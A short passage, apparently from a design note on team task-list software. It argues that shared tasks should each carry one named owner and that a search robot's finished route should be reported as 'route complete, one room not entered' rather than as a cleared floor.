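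The new version hides teammates' tasks unless the user asks for them. This keeps an operator's screen clear, but a commander needs to see everyone's tasks without asking. Each shared task should have one name beside it, even if several people help, so that nobody assumes someone else is dealing with it.

A task list can also mislead a commander by showing a task as done. Suppose a robot completes its route through the second floor and the software shades "search second floor" as done, although one door was locked. A commander who looks only at the list may send officers past that room as if someone had cleared it. The entry should read "route complete, one room not entered", and a named person should confirm the result before anyone treats the floor as searched.
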